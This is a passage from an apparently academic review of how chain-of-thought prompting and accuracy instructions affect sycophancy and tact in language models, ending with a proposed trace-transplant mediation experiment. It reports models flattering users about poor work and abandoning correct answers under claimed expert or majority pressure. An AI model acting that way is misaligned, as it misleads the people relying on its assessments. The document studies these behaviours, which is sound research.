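Every comparison between no reasoning and low effort also changed the model. The no-reasoning condition used Claude 3.5 Sonnet in place of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash in place of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the ChatGPT version of GPT-4o in place of o4-mini. The newer models may have been franker because of other differences between the models. Only the comparison between low and medium effort kept the model the same, and there φ did not differ significantly. Introducing reasoning could still matter more than increasing it.

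The instructions had much clearer effects. φ rose sharply when the model was instructed to put accurate, informative feedback ahead of the other person's feelings, a goal repeated in the question itself. It fell sharply under the opposite instruction, to make someone feel good rather than inform them, and an instruction to do both produced a more even balance.

People respond to such goals much less than the models do. In the human experiment by Yoon and colleagues, φ was 0.49 for people trying to be informative, 0.37 for those trying to be kind, and 0.36 for those trying to be both. The comparison is approximate because people saw ratings of up to three hearts and the models saw one to five stars.

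Reasoning also seemed to strengthen the effect of the instruction to please, and the sharpest change came between no reasoning and low effort. Under that instruction, the models moved towards a low φ and a high weight on presentation, with little weight on information or the listener's feelings. Murthy and colleagues regard this combination as a signature of sycophancy, since the speaker mainly wants to look kind. Reasoning did not strengthen the effect of the informative instruction as much.

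If the amplification explanation is right, reasoning should strengthen an instruction to inform as well as an instruction to please. The difference between the two may arise because the informative instruction had already brought φ close to its maximum of 1, so reasoning could hardly have raised it further. The change of model is a problem here too, because a newer model may simply follow its instructions more closely.

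All these answers were single letters from a multiple-choice list, so the padding that appeared under chain of thought in sales talk could not have appeared in this experiment. In a real reply, a model that picks the letter for "terrible" might surround the same word with several sentences of sympathy.

### When tact survives the instruction

*Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* used the same eight phrases and then had people and models write their own replies. When the goal was to be informative about a poor performance, people often chose "bad", but models sometimes kept to softer phrases. So an instruction to be informative doesn't always stop a model from softening its reply, even without a step-by-step prompt.

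How much an accuracy instruction can change a model's choices depends on what the model does by default. GPT-4o's choices with no stated goal had a correlation of 0.99 with its choices under the informative goal, so the instruction could change very little. Llama 3.3 70B's default choices correlated more strongly with its choices under the combined goal of being informative and kind (0.80) than with its choices under the informative goal alone (0.64).

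The stated goal also visibly affected free-text replies. Judges compared a reply a model wrote for the stated goal with one it wrote for another goal, and preferred the matching reply 75% of the time. When people wrote the replies, judges preferred the matching one about 66% of the time.

Liu, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?*, found that chain-of-thought prompting skewed models towards helpfulness over honesty, and that prompts could steer these values to some degree. This earlier result seems to conflict with the lean towards information, but a reasoning model could become more helpful in this sense while giving less weight to the listener's feelings. Helpfulness here includes rounding the time, which doesn't flatter the listener, and leaving out details the listener doesn't need.

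The wording of an accuracy instruction matters because an instruction to be truthful can have a different effect from an instruction to be informative. For example, "It's 3:58" is more accurate than "It's about four", but the rounded answer may be better for someone deciding whether to put the kettle on. A study that tests one of these instructions has not necessarily tested the other.

### Accuracy as a motive in people

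Psychologists have studied a similar question in people in research on motivated reasoning. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) start from a distinction between directional and accuracy motivation, which they trace to Ziva Kunda's work in 1990. Someone with a directional motivation wants to reach a particular conclusion, such as that their own party's policy is good. Someone with an accuracy motivation wants to reach the correct conclusion, whatever it is, and pays more attention to the quality of the arguments.

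Experimenters motivate people to be accurate by asking them to be even-handed, or by warning them that they will have to justify their opinions later. They create a directional motivation by, for example, drawing attention to a person's party. In one experiment on a US energy law from 2007, people who expected to explain their party loyalty moved closer to their party's position, but those who expected to justify their opinion of the law did not.

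Pate and colleagues repeated that experiment and three others with ten models, half of them reasoning models. The original experiments had 8,558 participants. For each condition, they compared each model's average opinion with the human average, using a measure on which 1 means that the models and people ranked the conditions in exactly the same order. The highest score was 0.529, for GPT-4o mini in the energy experiment, and most scores were much lower. The researchers conclude that the models did not reproduce human motivated reasoning.

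That conclusion covers the whole pattern of results, including the effects of party endorsements and of strong and weak arguments, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the accuracy instruction. A model could follow that instruction closely and still differ from people in everything else. The human evidence has a similar gap, because an experiment on fracking and carbon nanotubes used the accuracy prompt only alongside a correction of the misleading information.

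The motivation in the prompt also affected whether models answered. In the energy experiment, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 often declined to give an opinion when the prompt contained no motivation, and Claude 3 Haiku declined only when the motivation was directional. If an accuracy instruction leads a model to answer when it would otherwise decline, comparing only the answers given can be misleading.

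### Giving reasons and having to defend them

Pate and colleagues also repeated the experiments with five non-reasoning models, which they asked to "provide your reasoning before the final answer". They argue that this request is not an accuracy instruction, because giving reasons is only communication, whereas an accuracy motivation comes from expecting to defend a position.

This is a problem for the justification explanation, which holds that writing reasons is enough to favour the answer that is easiest to defend. If models worked as people do, a step-by-step prompt would produce the shift only if it also said that someone would challenge the answer. A defender could reply that models learned from essays, exam answers and arguments, whose writers mostly gave reasons because they expected a reader to judge them.

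Asking for reasons did make the models more self-consistent. In two of the experiments, models gave an opinion of a policy and also rated the arguments for and against it. The table shows how closely the opinions matched the ratings, again on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Who answered | Oil drilling and immigration, no reasons | The same, with reasons | Taxes and education, no reasons | The same, with reasons |
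|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.65 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.31 | 0.66 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.68 |
| People | 0.79 | not tested | 0.90 | not tested |

The reasoning explanation predicts this, because a model that has written about the arguments can use them. The justification explanation also predicts it, because a model would choose an opinion that fits the reasons it has just given. The request did not bring the models' opinions closer to people's.

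Two of the four experiments by Pate and colleagues included accuracy conditions, so accuracy instructions were combined with a request for reasoning. But they report the overall match with people, which doesn't show whether reasoning made the accuracy instruction more or less effective. The answers were also opinions on public policy, and there was no listener to please.

### Asking for sincerity

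Surveys about sensitive topics often begin by assuring people that nobody will judge their answers. Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025), in *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, tested this assurance on three models. They created 5,441 imaginary Americans with attributes such as age, party and church attendance, had the models answer survey questions as those people, and compared the answers with those of real respondents.

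For nine of the ten questions, they identified one answer as the socially desirable one, such as more government help with health insurance. They measured how far the models leaned towards it with

D = [S(model) − S(people)] / Z,

where S is the share choosing the desirable answer. For questions with a graded scale, S is the average position on the scale, and Z is the length of the scale (otherwise Z is 1). A positive D means that the model gives the desirable answer too often.

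Chapala and colleagues added one of two instructions before the question. One, the sincerity preamble, told the model that there were no correct answers and that it should answer "honestly and without concern for how your answers might be perceived". The other told it to value logic and objectivity and to put reasoning before emotion. In a third condition, they instead changed the question to ask what this respondent would think. The table gives the average absolute value of D and how much each change added to it. Bold marks the changes that were statistically clear across the nine questions.

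| Model | Original gap | Sincerity preamble | Logic and objectivity | Third-person question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.314 | −0.043 | −0.051 | **−0.064** |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.178 | +0.020 | −0.018 | +0.029 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.198 | **+0.065** | **+0.042** | **−0.043** |

Asking for honesty increased GPT-4.1-mini's gap by about a third. The model already leaned towards the desirable answer on all but one question, so the increase mostly means that its answers became more conventional. The effect was especially large on a question about admitting refugees.

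Chapala and colleagues suggest that asking for sincerity draws attention to the fact that someone is evaluating the answers, but they didn't test this. The instruction may also have been ambiguous. When a model is playing a conservative churchgoer, a request for "genuine thoughts" could mean the churchgoer's thoughts or the views the model would give without the persona. The desirable answer was also the more left-leaning one on all nine questions, so a drift towards the model's usual views could look like a preference for desirable answers.

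The instruction about logic is more relevant to the register explanation. The prompt mentioned reasoning, but the models had to reply with a single number, so they wrote no reasoning. GPT-4.1-mini's answers still changed, as the register explanation predicts if the instruction itself is the signal. Few other experiments come this close to testing that prediction.

The evidence is modest, though. The change was small, and it was clear in only one of the three models. The instruction also described a kind of personality, which is a stronger hint than "Let's think step by step". Unexpectedly, the appeal to logic over emotion produced more socially acceptable answers, when it might have evoked a blunt analyst.

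The third-person question worked better than either instruction in GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 8B, even though it didn't mention honesty. Describing a different situation may have reduced the pressure to give a respectable answer. The wording also made clear whose opinion the question was about, which might explain the improvement without any effect of register.

### Honesty against making a good impression

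Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, had nine models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 families answer a personality questionnaire as 50 invented people with preset personalities. Each model answered once when told to be as honest as possible and once when told to make a really good impression.

They estimated each persona's score on five traits and measured the effect of the instruction as

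d = average change in score / standard deviation of the changes,

with the signs arranged so that a positive d always means a more flattering personality. A large d means that the change was consistent. If nearly every persona's score rose by a small amount, d could still be large.

When the models rated statements one at a time, the ratings of all nine moved in the flattering direction on all five traits, and all 45 changes were statistically significant. Okada and colleagues then presented the same 60 statements in pairs that were about equally flattering, and had the models choose the one that better described the persona. Only four of the 45 changes were still significant.

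This shows that models can follow an instruction to give a good impression. There was no condition without an instruction, so it doesn't show whether an instruction to be honest removes an existing bias. The models' ordinary answers might have matched the honest ones, matched the flattering ones, or fallen somewhere in between.

A shift can disappear because the answer format hides it. If a pair sets being tidy against being curious, and both sound equally good, neither choice makes a better impression. The instruction to impress was still in the prompt, but the paired answers had little room to reflect it. An accuracy instruction could seem to work for the same reason if the menu of phrases about the cake were badly chosen. The paired format also generally produced personality estimates that matched the intended personalities less well than single ratings did.

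### Independence under social pressure

The largest of these studies, *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (Kim and Flanigan, 2026), comes closest to comparing a reasoning prompt with an instruction to resist other people's opinions. The study covers 972,000 responses from nine models to 1,000 factual and 2,000 moral questions, each with two options. A note before the question claimed, without giving reasons, that experts or a majority of respondents had chosen one of the options. The note favoured the official answer in half of the cases.

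They measured how often a model abandoned a right answer when the note contradicted it (the harmful rate) and how often it abandoned a wrong answer when the note supported the right one (the beneficial rate). They compared an ordinary prompt with one that asked for one or two sentences of reasoning first and one that told the model not to conform to outside consensus unless the evidence supported it. The table shows the averages for the moral questions with the most strongly worded notes.

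| Prompt | Gave up a right answer | Gave up a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 37.1% | 36.8% |
| Reason briefly first | 50.7% | 51.0% |
| Judge independently | 16.3% | 17.2% |

The independence instruction made all nine models less likely to follow the notes, but it didn't make them more accurate, because they followed helpful notes less often as well as harmful ones, to about the same degree. The models did become more selective on factual questions, where the ratio of the beneficial rate to the harmful rate rose from about 1.6 to 1.95.

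The effect of reasoning is less certain than the averages suggest. Kim and Flanigan report that reasoning raised the harmful rate on moral questions in seven of the nine models, but their table shows a rise in six. Using the table's figures, their test gives a p-value of about 0.10, not the 0.02 they report. The rate for Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model, rose from 11.5% to 90.7%. Without that model, the average rises from 40.4% to 45.7%, less than half the increase across all nine.

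When a note appealed to experts on a moral question, GPT-4o gave up a right answer 10.0% of the time with the ordinary prompt, 32.1% after brief reasoning and 56.0% when it could reason at length. Yet Feng and colleagues found that reasoning made five of six models more resistant to a suggested answer. The results may differ partly because the kinds of pressure differed. A note about what experts think is also evidence, so a model that takes it into account isn't necessarily being sycophantic.

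The reasoning prompt included a mild independence instruction, telling the model to ignore "any irrelevant social noise". GPT-4o still gave in more often. Every reasoning prompt contained this phrase, so it is unclear whether the phrase helped a little, did nothing or even drew attention to the note. The full independence instruction and the reasoning prompt never appeared together.

The two rates are nearly equal on moral questions, which Kim and Flanigan call directional blindness. There is also a simpler explanation. Before seeing any note, the models agreed with the official moral answers only 50.3% of the time, which is no better than chance. If a model's answers are unrelated to the official ones, labelling them right or wrong divides them more or less at random, and both groups should give way equally often. The rates were still similar when Kim and Flanigan repeated the analysis on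 questions where at least seven of the nine models agreed with each other, but even there the models matched the official answer only about 51% of the time.

### A floor can look like a cure

A hypothetical experiment combining the two instructions might find that reasoning raises the share of flattering replies about bad cakes from 40% to 56% without an accuracy instruction, and from 10% to 17% with one. The increase would fall from 16 percentage points to 7, so by that measure the accuracy instruction would remove more than half of the shift.

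The result is different in log-odds. The log-odds of a share p are log[p / (1 − p)], which stretches differences near 0% and 100%.

| | Without reasoning | With reasoning | Change in points | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No accuracy instruction | 40% | 56% | +16 | +0.65 |
| Accuracy instruction | 10% | 17% | +7 | +0.61 |

Reasoning multiplies the odds of a flattering reply by nearly the same factor in both rows, a little under two. The accuracy instruction made flattery much rarer but hardly changed the effect of reasoning on its odds.

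The polite-speech model gives a reason to take log-odds seriously. If a speaker has only a kind phrase and a blunt one to choose from, the formula for choosing a phrase simplifies to

log[P(kind) / P(blunt)] = α · (U_kind − U_blunt).

Here U is a phrase's total score. Suppose reasoning adds a fixed amount to the kind phrase's score and the accuracy instruction subtracts a fixed amount from it. Reasoning then changes the log-odds equally with and without the instruction. The change in percentage points is smaller with the instruction only because the kind phrase's share starts closer to zero.

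The percentages may matter more to someone using the model, since 7 extra flattering replies in a hundred are better than 16, but they can be misleading to someone working out the cause. With 100 replies in each condition, the rise from 40% to 56% would be statistically significant and the rise from 10% to 17% would not. A researcher who looked only at significance would report that the accuracy instruction had eliminated the shift.

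The same formula also makes the amplification explanation easier to test. If reasoning raised α by half and changed nothing else, it would multiply the log-odds by 1.5, and a 10% share of flattering replies would fall to under 4% because the speaker would pursue accuracy more consistently. A rise from 10% to 17% would count against this simple version of amplification, even though it is smaller than the rise without the instruction.

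### The instruction is also a cue

None of these studies crosses an accuracy instruction with a step-by-step prompt and measures how sociable the answers are. Murthy and colleagues came closest, but they varied reasoning effort and the model together. Even a clear result from such a study would be hard to interpret, because an accuracy instruction gives the model a different goal and also suggests a different situation. People use phrases like "Please provide an accurate assessment" in reports and reviews, but rarely in casual conversation with friends.

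If the accuracy instruction removed the shift completely, on any scale, the result would fit all three explanations. Under the register explanation, the instruction would have turned the chat into a review. Under the reasoning explanation, the model could have used the steps to work out how to comfort the baker without the instruction, and to work out what was wrong with the cake with it. Under the justification explanation, "terrible" would have become the easier answer to defend.

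The instruction might also have dictated the answer. Murthy and colleagues explicitly told the model not to put the listener's feelings first. If a model then calls a one-star cake "terrible", it has followed the instruction, and we learn little about why reasoning had made it kinder.

A persistent shift wouldn't prove the reasoning explanation either. "Let's think step by step" could still evoke a patient teacher after a sentence about accuracy, since such a teacher may be both accurate and encouraging. In tests where agreement with the user developed within the trace, a single sentence at the start of the prompt might have had too little influence by the end. The accuracy instruction could also evoke a register that produces its own conventional answers, as the request for sincerity may have done in GPT-4.1-mini.

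People can ask for the truth in a casual or a formal register. They might say "Go on, be honest, was it awful?" or "Please provide an accurate assessment of the cake", but only the second sounds like a review. If both requests had the same effect on a model's answers, the shared goal would be the more likely cause. If only the formal version removed the shift, register would be a better explanation.

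## An experiment that would separate the explanations

An experimenter can separate the effect of a step-by-step prompt from the effect of the reasoning it produces by saving a model's reasoning traces, then testing the model under a direct or a step-by-step instruction, with or without those traces. Anyone who can run an open-weight model (one whose parameters are free to download) can do this, because they control all the text the model receives, including the start of its reply.

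### The conditions

The experiment would use 300 variations on the bad-cake question. In each, a friend asks for an opinion of their baking, poem or presentation, and the prompt gives the model a private rating of the work, from one to five stars. The set should include good work as well as bad, because praise is warm in both cases but true only when the work is good.

The experimenter pairs each of two instructions, "Reply straight away" and "Let's think step by step," with each of five kinds of trace. The wording in the table is invented.

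| Trace | What the model has in front of it when it replies |
|---|---|
| None | Nothing between the prompt and the reply |
| Own | The trace it wrote for this scene under the step-by-step prompt: "Okay, she's probably nervous about this. One star, so it really was bad. But she'd want to fix it next time." |
| Transplanted | A trace another model wrote for the same scene under the same prompt |
| Neutral rewrite | Its own trace with the same steps in flat wording: "The friend may be nervous. One star indicates poor quality. The friend may want to improve the recipe." |
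| Tone only | Text as long and as warm as its own trace, with no reasoning: "Okay, what a nice thing to be asked. Let me just take a moment with this one." |

Half of the conditions include an accuracy instruction, giving 2 × 5 × 2 = 20 conditions in all. The instruction should be casual in some scenes ("be honest") and formal in others, because formal wording might itself suggest a review.

The experiment cuts off every trace before it reaches a decision about the response, because a full trace may contain the answer, as *Reasoning that Travels* (2026) also warns.

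The experimenter adds "My reply:" after the trace, and the model continues from there. In one run the model chooses from a fixed list of phrases, and in another it writes freely.

### Three effects, defined as differences

A reply is tactful if it is true but softened, such as calling a one-star cake "not amazing". Y is the share of replies that are tactful. Its first subscript is 1 for the step-by-step instruction and 0 for the direct one. Its second subscript is 1 with the model's own trace and 0 with no trace.

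instruction effect = Y₁₀ − Y₀₀

trace effect = Y₀₁ − Y₀₀

interaction = Y₁₁ − Y₁₀ − Y₀₁ + Y₀₀

The interaction is the amount by which the trace changes the instruction's effect. The three add up to the whole shift, Y₁₁ − Y₀₀.

This is a simple case of causal mediation analysis, a standard way to measure how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate step, the mediator. *Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms* (Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto, 2013) defines the direct effect as the change in the outcome when the treatment changes and the mediator stays as it was. The indirect effect is the change in the outcome when the treatment stays the same and the mediator takes the value it would have had under the other treatment.

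In studies of people, researchers can't observe every combination of a cause and its intermediate effect. In one published example, a news story about immigration makes readers anxious, which may change their opinions. No reader can both read the story and have exactly the anxiety they would have had without it. Observing the combinations is much easier with a language model, because the experimenter can save the trace produced under one instruction and place it under the other, and the model retains nothing from the earlier run.

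A fuller version of the method splits the total effect into four parts. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* explains that one part is zero if the reference value of the mediator is the value it takes without the treatment. Here that value is "no trace", so three parts are enough.

### An invented example

The table gives three invented sets of results, with the shares in per cent and the effects in percentage points.

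| Neither | Instruction alone | Trace alone | Both | Instruction effect | Trace effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 52 | 44 | 56 | 12 | 4 | 0 |
| 40 | 42 | 54 | 56 | 2 | 14 | 0 |
| 40 | 42 | 44 | 56 | 2 | 4 | 10 |

An ordinary comparison would find 40% without chain of thought and 56% with it in every row. In the top row, 12 of the 16 points come from the instruction and would appear even if the model wrote no reasoning. In the middle row, 14 points come from the trace. In the bottom row, neither the instruction nor the trace adds much alone, which could happen if the model uses a trace only when the prompt asks for one.

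### How many scenes

Suppose the experimenter accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise from 40% to 52%. With different scenes in each condition, the number needed per condition is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [0.40 · 0.60 + 0.52 · 0.48] / 0.12² ≈ 267.

Using the same scenes in every condition usually reduces this number. If the instruction changed 16% of replies from not tactful to tactful and 4% from tactful to not tactful, about 107 scenes would be enough to detect the 12-point effect, so 300 is a comfortable number.

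Without pairing, detecting a 12-point interaction takes about 535 scenes per condition, because the interaction estimate combines the uncertainty of four shares. Detecting the 4-point trace effect in the top row takes about 2,400, so a null result with 300 scenes would not show that the trace had no effect.

Sampling more replies to the same scenes is a poor substitute for adding more scenes. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted hints into models' thinking and sampled 100 replies to each of 50 queries. This gives a precise result for each query, but if replies to the same query had a correlation of 0.3, the 5,000 replies would contain about as much information about queries in general as 163 independent ones.

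### Published designs that come close

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, changed the trace and the instruction one at a time on six maths and logic tasks, most with at least 500 questions. When they corrupted the numbers in GPT-3.5-Turbo's traces on GSM8K, its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 1.8%, while rewording the instruction made no difference. But on the addition of long numbers, corrupting the trace lowered accuracy only from 78.2% to 76.4%, while rewording the instruction lowered it to 53.2%.

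Bao and colleagues' results also show why the interaction matters. On ProofWriter, a set of logic puzzles, rewording the instruction lowered accuracy by 0.3 points when the model had its own trace and by 17.0 points when it had a perfect one. An experiment with only one kind of trace would have missed this difference. But the study reworded instructions or added misleading hints, never compared a direct instruction with a step-by-step one, and measured only accuracy.

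In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) used a more social cue, a note saying that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. They selected traces that never mentioned the professor and measured how much of the note's effect passed through them. This indirect effect was clearly different from zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions. The direct effect was larger than the indirect effect for Gemma 3 4B on two of the sets, and smaller for Llama 3 8B on two. The experiment proposed here would centre on their method, with "Let's think step by step" replacing the note and a tactful answer replacing the favoured one.

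In their trace swaps, Chen and colleagues varied the trace and the model that read it, but not the instruction. They split the variation in results into a sum with no interaction term, so any interaction between trace and model ended up in the remainder. The remainder was at most 1.2% of the variation in accuracy with complete traces, but it reached 23.8% with one set of partial traces.

### Why the trace needs rewriting

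A transplanted trace carries both content and tone, and either could cause its effect. Replies could become more tactful because of the thought that the friend wants to improve her recipe, or because of the cosy "Okay, she's probably nervous about this". Suppose that, under the direct instruction, 40% of replies are tactful with no trace, 54% with the model's own trace, 42% with the neutral rewrite and 52% with the tone-only text. In these invented results, tone accounts for most of the 14-point trace effect. If the neutral rewrite gave 52% and the tone-only text 42%, content would account for most of it.

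But rewriting a text to change one feature usually changes others too. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, measured how features such as positive sentiment affect reward models, which score the replies of other models. When they had a model change the sentiment of a text, it also tended to correct typos. Comparing the original with the rewrite would therefore mix the effect of sentiment with the effect of fixing typos.

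Their solution is to rewrite twice. Applied to the cake, the experimenter would rewrite a trace in a neutral tone, then rewrite the result in the original tone, and calculate

tone effect = Y(restored tone) − Y(neutral).

Both versions have now been through the rewriting model, so side effects such as corrected typos cancel out. Reber and colleagues prove that this works if the side effects are the same whether the model removes or restores the feature, and if they simply add to the feature's effect. Changes in length could easily break the first condition, since removing warmth tends to shorten a text and restoring it tends to lengthen it.

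The lengths can be matched. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) compares reasoning written in hedged, confident and neutral tones, and the versions differ in length by only 1.5 tokens on average. However, its checks counted tokens and words of certainty or doubt, so they can't show that every version kept every step. For the cake traces, people who don't know which version they are reading should list the steps in each, so that the experimenter can discard pairs whose steps don't match.

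Research on training gives another reason to include a neutral control. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) describes training models on replies that GPT-4o had rewritten to sound warmer. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, 2026) describes training models on a larger set of similar conversations, with and without the warm rewriting. Llama 3.1 8B's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell from 74% to 65% after training on the warm replies and by the same amount after training on the original ones, so without the control, warmth would have seemed to cause the whole drop.

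Tone and content also overlap in social questions. "She'd be hurt if I said that" sounds sympathetic, but it is a step in the reasoning too. A neutral rewrite can say that a blunt reply may cause distress, but leaving out the friend's feelings would change the reasoning. The experiment can therefore isolate only the tone of the wording.

### Scoring warmth, length and truth

A program can count the words. To measure truthfulness, a judge who sees only the reply guesses the star rating, and the score is the distance between the guess and the real rating. A judge who reads "Not amazing, but I loved the icing" might guess three stars for a one-star cake, an error of two. Another judge rates warmth without knowing the real rating, so a false compliment doesn't lower the warmth score.

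Combining these scores can hide the difference between kindness and flattery. *FIGS* (2026) reports a test in which a model answered 50 prompts in six styles. Five styles required it to reach the right conclusion, and the sixth required it to agree with the user whether or not the user was right. An existing measure of whether a reply accepts the user's framing flagged 70% to 96% of replies in each style. It gave correct replies that worked within the user's framing the same score as flattery.

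Judge models may also give longer replies higher marks for warmth. The experimenter can check this by having the judge score the same reply with and without padding and comparing the scores. *VoirDire* (2026) develops this kind of calibration in detail. Its mathematics still holds when the rewrites are imperfect, as long as accidental changes are small compared with the intended one.

A judge can match human labels most of the time and still be poor at detecting the cases it is meant to find. Zaman and Srivastava's judge, used to detect traces that mentioned a hint, matched their own labels 80% of the time, but only 36% of the traces it flagged mentioned the hint, and it found only 31% of those that did. This can happen when most cases are easy negatives. A sample of the free-text replies therefore needs human labels, with enough clearly warm and clearly false replies to test the judge on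 both.

Some judgements are harder than others. Cohen's kappa measures agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ariel and colleagues used a judge to decide whether an answer contained a reasoning step. Its kappa with each of two people was about 0.7, similar to the kappa between those people. Kou and colleagues had models classify free-text interpretations of words like "some", but the best kappa was 0.57, so they based their main results on fixed options.

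Fixed options need no judge, because the experimenter can read the probability of each phrase directly from the model. But they can't show whether the model would pad its answer or add an apology, so the experiment also needs free-form responses.

### What could go wrong

The inserted text may be unlike anything the model would write. Imai and colleagues' method assumes that setting the mediator by hand affects the outcome only through the mediator, and they note that this is hard to ensure when the intervention is strong. The model's own trace avoids this problem under the step-by-step prompt, because the model wrote it there. Under "Reply straight away", the same trace makes the model appear to have just disobeyed, which might affect its answer and show up as an interaction.

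Writing the start of the model's reply can also cause problems. The experimenter can check for them by comparing these forced replies with short ones the model gives unaided. On competition maths, Ariel and colleagues found similar accuracy for the two on the same questions, 27.9% and 24.3%, but one of their models behaved unusually when they started its reply. The experimenter should run the same check for warmth.

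"Reply straight away" is itself a cue, perhaps to be brisk. If it makes replies blunter, the step-by-step instruction will seem to make them kinder. A small extra group with neither instruction would show which instruction is responsible for the difference.

Some models will reason anyway, especially in free text. Discarding those replies would be risky because the step-by-step instruction probably produces more of them, so the remaining scenes would no longer be comparable. It is better to keep every reply, report how many contain reasoning, and rely on the fixed options for the no-trace conditions.

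Finally, a result may hold for only one family of models. Shi and colleagues found that increasingly warm prompts lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on GSM8K from 91.5% to 84.6%, while one warm prompt raised Llama 3.1 8B's from 39.0% to 64.6%. They suspect that this prompt's detail helped Llama organize its reasoning. Even models from the same company can differ. In *Making Reasoning Matter*, Paul, West and colleagues (2024) changed maths problems and traces separately. For ChatGPT, the effect through the trace was 56.3 points and the direct effect was 1.0, while for GPT-4 they were 21.0 and 30.0. The cake experiment should therefore cover at least three families and report each separately, because an average could hide opposite effects.

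### Results that would count against each explanation

| Explanation | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Reasoning | The tone-only text produces the shift, or the neutral rewrite removes it |
| Register: the instruction is the signal | The instruction has almost no effect without a trace, as in the 40, 42, 54, 56 example |
| Register: the tone of the trace is the signal | The neutral rewrite leaves the shift intact, and the tone-only text produces none |
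| Justification | Replies move towards phrases that people had rated in advance as harder to defend |
| Amplification | The trace makes replies less truthful even when the prompt asks for accuracy |
| Conversational reasoning | The neutral rewrite removes the inner debate, but the shift and the truth scores stay the same |

The test of amplification needs some three-star work, where an accuracy instruction is less likely to bring false praise close to zero.

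The reasoning and justification explanations would still be hard to separate, because they predict nearly the same results for every kind of trace used here. Defensibility ratings help only when the phrase that best fits the facts is not also the easiest to defend. Adding the trace one sentence at a time could also help by showing how early the shift appears. *Thought Branches* (2025) describes a method that moves the opening sentences of a trace to a prompt without the original hint and samples 100 answers at each point.

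The neutral rewrite can't distinguish the tone version of the register explanation from the conversational-reasoning explanation. The tone-only text can distinguish them if it contains no debate, but even a line like "Wait, is that fair to her?" may prompt a model to reconsider.

If the instruction shifted the replies even when the model wrote no reasoning trace, the result would also be ambiguous. Written steps could not have caused that part of the shift, but the instruction might have led the model to weigh the friend's feelings more carefully within its layers. From the replies alone, that would look the same as a change of register.
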